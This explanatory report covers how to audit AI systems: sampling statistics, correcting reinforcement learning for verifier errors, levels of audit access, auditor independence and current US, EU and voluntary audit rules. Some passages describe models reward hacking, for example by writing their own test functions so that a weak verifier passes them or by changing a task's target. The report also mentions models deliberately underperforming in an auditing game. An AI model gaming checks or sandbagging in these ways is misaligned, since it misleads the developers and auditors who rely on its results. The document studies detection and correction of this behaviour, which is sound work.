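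Stratifying can also make an estimate more precise. Suppose 10% of programs are database programs, and 30% of those are insecure, compared with 1% of other programs. The overall rate is then 3.9%. Checking 200 random programs gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The best split of those 200 checks is 68 database programs and 132 others, which reduces the standard error to about 1.0 point. Random sampling would need 409 programs to match that. This method, called *Neyman allocation*, assigns more checks to groups that are large or whose results vary a lot.

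*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if the auditor already has an easily obtained score for every output, audits should concentrate where that score tends to differ most from the expert's verdict. A group of outputs for which the score is nearly always right needs few checks, even if it contains many defects.

The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling. The 200 programs in the example would contain about 22 insecure ones, an apparent rate of 11%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) explains the standard correction, which is to divide each result by its probability of selection. If the 200 came from 10,000 programs, each database program stands for about 15 others of its kind and each remaining program for about 68, and the estimate returns to 3.9%. Every output must have some chance of selection. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single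 defect can then stand for hundreds and greatly change the estimate.

Stratifying the sample helps little if the groups have similar defect rates. It can do harm if the auditor checks too few outputs from a group that seems safe but contains a new fault.

### Spending costly checks during training

A developer may also use expert checks to correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a developer generally cannot tell from the rewards and outputs seen in training which wrong answers the verifier has accepted. Checking some of the answers can correct the training, but only if the correction is stronger than the pressure from the false rewards.

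Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ask which answers to check. A weak verifier scores every answer, and a strong one decides whether a passing answer is genuine. As in the first section's example of sixteen attempts, an answer's push is its reward minus the average for its group, meaning all the answers to the same prompt. In the version they mostly use, training also divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If k of K answers pass and the rest all get the same failing reward, the push towards each passing answer is

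√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

For a group of 16 answers this gives:

| Answers that pass | Push towards each passing answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

An undetected hack therefore gains most when few other answers to the same prompt pass. Li and colleagues check the groups with the fewest passes first, including every passing answer in a group. Suppose four groups have 2, 4, 6 and 12 passing answers and the developer can make an average of eight checks. The first two groups use six. The third needs six but only two remain, so the developer checks the whole group with a probability of one in three, which keeps the average at eight.

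The penalty for a caught hack matters as much as the order. In the LeetCode experiment, a passing program earned 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. Suppose a group contains four hacks that pass and twelve failures, so the average reward is 1.25. Before dividing by the spread, each hack's reward is 2.25 above the average, so training encourages hacking. If the developer lowers the hacks' reward to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If the developer lowers it to −2.5, the average becomes −0.25 and each hack's reward is 2.25 below it, so training discourages hacking as strongly as it had encouraged it.

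### Results on LeetCode

LeetCode is a collection of programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by writing its own test function, which the weak verifier then ran. The strong verifier used the problem's real tests. Li and colleagues started from a model that cheated in 24% of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps, with a budget of about a third of the passing answers and the −2.5 penalty. Each auditing method had three runs:

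| Answers checked | Hacks in the last ten steps | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Single passing answers at random | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,575 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,353 |

Checking the low-pass groups first took about half as many checks because the budget was a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed as the hacks disappeared. The results also held on new problems, where models from the random-order runs cheated in 49–62% of answers and models from the low-pass runs cheated in at most 0.3%.

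The method worked when Li and colleagues set the checking budget at a fifth of the passing answers, but failed when they cut it to a tenth (40% and 45% hacks in two runs). It also failed when a caught hack received only the ordinary failing reward. Both failures fit the condition that Moya and colleagues give, because the correction was too weak to outweigh the reward for uncaught hacks.

### Why unbiased checks can cost accuracy

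A developer might prefer random checks with an *unbiased* correction, which gives the same result on average as checking everything. If each passing answer has a 28% chance of being checked, the developer divides the correction by 0.28. Li and colleagues tried this in Countdown-Code, where a 3-billion-parameter model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target. A pass earned 1.2 and the intended penalty for a hack was −0.8, so the correction was −2. Dividing it by 0.28 gave about −7.14, so a caught hack received −5.94, and the average over caught and uncaught hacks was −0.8.

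This reduced hacking to below 1%, but the models' accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with the low-pass method (about 41% against 52% in one pair of runs). A second unbiased method, which corrects the pushes for a whole group at once, scored 8.0 to 11.5 points below the low-pass method. Checking every passing answer gave accuracy within about two points of the low-pass method, which needed 28% as many checks. Since the unbiased group method makes the same correction on average as a full audit, its loss of accuracy must come from its randomness and the way it distributes the checks. Li and colleagues haven't identified which part of the randomness is responsible, and the group method caused no clear loss of accuracy on LeetCode.

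Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed that group correction in an October 2026 blog post. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues checked in the opposite order, concentrating on groups with more passing answers. They were not training a model but estimating the results a full test suite would have given for a fixed collection of coding-agent attempts. A group with twelve unverified passes may matter more for an estimate, because twelve rewards could be wrong, while a group with two may matter more for training, because each false reward has a greater effect on the model. Even for estimates, the best order may depend on the data. When Li and colleagues redistributed the group correction's checks to reduce its variance in Countdown-Code, they also favoured groups with few passes, and this recovered 6.8 points of accuracy in the single run they tried.

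Developers can also use demanding checks to train an auditor that is easier to run. Kong, Xu and colleagues did this in *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) for simulated robots whose training examples were scored using imagined videos of their actions. They compared 32,000 imagined videos with what happened when the robots acted, and trained an auditor to recognise overrated examples. Rejecting the examples it flagged raised the robots' success rate by about 1.5 percentage points, to 76%.

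### What the checks used in training leave out

Checks chosen to correct training can't also be used to estimate how often the system cheats. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55–63% of the answers checked by the low-pass method were hacks, compared with 44–46% when the groups were in random order. Weighting the results can't correct for this difference, because many high-pass groups had no chance of being checked. The developer therefore needs a separate random sample to measure the hacking rate, and should keep that sample out of training.

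Li and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, for 40 steps at a time, after hacking had begun. In both experiments, the strong verifier was practical to run on every output. The researchers assume this verifier is reliable, and warn that training would push a model towards any of the verifier's blind spots.

If the strong verifier were just a larger set of functional tests, it would miss the database hole in the customer-lookup program. To catch such holes, the developer would have to include a security review in the strong verifier. If an engineer spent twenty minutes on each program, the 1,353 checks in an average low-pass run would take about 450 hours.

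## What must an auditor be given, and do current rules require it?

An auditor with an ordinary customer account can test a coding agent, but usually can't see its training score or a random sample of other customers' programs. Most audits need this kind of information, which only the developer or its customers can supply.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs the exact definition of the training score, including its weights and penalties, the code of any verifier and the instructions to raters. Without this, they can't tell which qualities the score leaves out, or whether other evidence is independent of it. For example, an outsider who saw only the good results of OpenAI's user test of GPT-4o might not have realised that the test and the reward both used thumbs-up ratings. The auditor should also ask which tests the developer used to choose between versions, because choosing the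 version that scores best on a test inflates its score on that test.

Without the reference model, the auditor can measure how good the current system is, but not what the optimisation changed. A blind comparison only requires sending requests to both models, so the developer doesn't have to share the reference model's weights. It does have to keep that model in working order, with its original instructions and settings. If the auditor wants to isolate the effect of one reward, the developer will usually have to train a model for that comparison.

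The auditor also needs a random sample of real outputs, because a sample picked by the developer can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a developer shares only the programs its AI wrote for customers who agreed to the use of their data, and all business customers refused. If half of all programs are written for business customers, and 8% of those are insecure compared with 2% of the rest, the true rate is 5% but the rate in the sample will be about 2%. Checking the sample more thoroughly would not correct this error.

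Outcome data often belong to someone other than the developer. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, relied on a hospital's health records. With only the developer's files, they couldn't have compared risk scores with how ill the patients were.

The auditor needs access to the model's internals only for some faults. A security engineer can find the security hole in the customer-lookup program by reading its code. Internals matter more when a model's answers conceal the fault, as in the auditing game where people who saw only outputs couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

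### Can an auditor manage with queries alone?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more than *black-box* access, which only lets them send requests and read the replies. *White-box* access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. *Outside-the-box* access gives them information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results. Most of the items listed above are outside-the-box access.

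One objection to black-box audits is that testing a finite number of requests cannot guarantee good behaviour on all the others. This matters most for faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as misbehaviour triggered by a particular phrase. An auditor can estimate the average quality of ordinary work from a random sample, so the objection matters less there.

Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying a system's parts separately. Suppose a coding product runs every program through a security scanner before the customer sees it. The product may look safe while the model writes more and more insecure code, and customers who use the model without the scanner will receive it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

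They use flattery to show what access to a model's internals could add. An auditor who worries that an assistant adapts its answers to users' politics can check its replies for signs of this. With white-box access, the auditor could also train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way. Success would be much weaker evidence that the model does flatter them, because a model can represent a user's politics without adapting its answers to them.

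Further training can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who finds a loss of quality could use a similar method. If training on a few examples of secure code restores the agent's old standard, the agent was probably still able to write secure code but had stopped doing so.

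*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum may not be enough. An auditor looking for hidden degradation could do more with black-box access to two models and the definition of the score than with full access to the weights of one.

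### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A leak could give competitors their trade secrets or let criminals use a dangerous model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** The auditor runs tests on the developer's servers through a restricted connection and never receives the weights. In one version, the auditor writes the tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
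- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules punish auditors who reveal secrets, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues note that a small part of a model's weights would probably be harmless to share, while the results of some calculations based on the weights might let an outsider reconstruct the model even if the developer withholds the weights themselves. They therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

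Later work addresses whether the auditor can trust what the developer provides. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends running an AI agent inside protected hardware that issues a signed statement of which code and settings it ran. The agent's actions go into a log that an outside witness helps to protect, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. An auditor could use these records to check that the version under test was the one serving customers, but would still have to judge whether that version behaved well.

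Genuine records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses. Its operators had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page. A log of an agent's programs should therefore state which programs it leaves out and why.

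### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to report favourable results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay private firms to measure their emissions. Formal safeguards limited a firm to auditing the same plant for three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

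The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

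Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangements cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in both groups, so it didn't come from using more honest firms. Pollution from the plants in the new scheme fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the regulator's harshest penalties, so accurate reports may have reduced pollution partly because the regulator acted on them.

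Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An AI audit could copy the repeat checks by having a second reviewer score a fifth of the outputs. But honest reviewers' judgements of code vary far more than instrument readings of smoke. METR, for example, found that maintainers rejected changes their own projects had already merged. Any penalty for inaccuracy would have to allow for honest disagreement.

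Plants under the old system also typically paid less than a proper audit cost, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the readings. A customer can similarly compare the fee for an AI audit with the work it requires. Comparing 1,060 programs from each of two models, at twenty minutes a program, takes an engineer about 700 hours. If the fee covers only a week's work, the auditor must be using a smaller sample or an automatic judge, and should state which in the report.

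### Auditors that share the system's blind spots

Many auditors now use AI for some of their checks. If the auditor's model comes from the same family as the audited model, it may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

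They then calculate the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault that the audited system missed. When the records needed to see the fault exist, this is the chance that the auditor's AI catches it multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it:

| Auditor | AI used for checking | Chance of catching the fault | Chance of reporting it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | Same model family as the audited system | 9.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
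| In-house team | Another company's model | 50.9% | 60% | 30.6% |
| In-house team | Several companies' models and a rule-based checker | 85.9% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | Several companies' models and a rule-based checker | 85.9% | 90% | 77.3% |

On these figures, an in-house team with different models finds and reports several times as many faults as an outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family. But Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them in real audits. The 9.9%, for example, comes from assuming that each model misses a fault 10% of the time and that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system. They also assumed the reporting rates.

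The ranking is less sensitive to the inputs than the percentages are. With the other inputs unchanged, the in-house team using another company's model would do worse than the outside firm in the first row only if it reported fewer than about 18% of the faults it caught. In Gujarat, auditors' incentives had a large effect on what they reported, so a reporting rate well below 60% is possible. A company can have both kinds of independence, as in the last row, because an outside firm can use different models too.

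Using another company's model may also help less than people expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Their calculation leaves out what human reviewers find on their own, so it has little bearing on an audit in which a security engineer reads every program.

### What current rules ask auditors to examine

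Illinois was the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it went further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, starting in 2028, of developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially complied with these and related duties. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident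 involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control.

A developer could therefore pass the audit even if its coding agent wrote less secure or less readable programs every year. The auditor would have a reason to examine security or readability only if they affected the catastrophic risks or the developer had included them in its framework. Even for safety, the law mainly requires the developer to do what it promised, so a developer that runs the weak test it promised could still comply.

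Under the law, a compliance auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't specifically mention training rewards, earlier models or random samples of customers' outputs, so an auditor who wanted them would have to show that the compliance audit required them.

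To keep auditors independent, Illinois bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. It does require the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report, which gives outsiders some chance to spot a careless audit.

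In September 2026, California passed two laws that focus more on regulating auditors than on requiring audits. One, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which nobody may sell certain kinds of AI audit without registering. Auditors must not have interests that would impair their independence, and they must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Registration may make auditors more trustworthy, but it doesn't give them a reference model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said an earlier version of the law neither required audits nor prescribed how to conduct them.

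The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), has the same agency select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. An early draft rewarded participation by presuming, in some lawsuits, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the official summary of the final law mentions no such protection. Working groups will help identify the standards. These groups could include ordinary quality if they interpret "risk" broadly enough, but the summary doesn't require it.

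The European Union has stronger powers to obtain access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access, including to source code. It may do this to check compliance when documents are insufficient, or to investigate *systemic risks*, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety or security. Insecure code that spread through thousands of products might qualify, but a modest fall in readability almost certainly wouldn't. The Commission decides when to use this power, so the Act doesn't guarantee regular audits of this kind.

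The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, most of which the EU has postponed until December 2027 or August 2028. These rules require automatic logs but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, don't require the logs to be protected against tampering.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Such an audit would reveal a hidden loss of quality only if those procedures required someone to look for one.

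Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could in principle examine its training rewards, earlier models and real outputs, which are most of what an auditor needs. But Amodei proposed them as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so they will probably concentrate on safety. Users of a coding agent would learn that its ordinary quality had fallen only if the companies also let the evaluators investigate quality and report on it.
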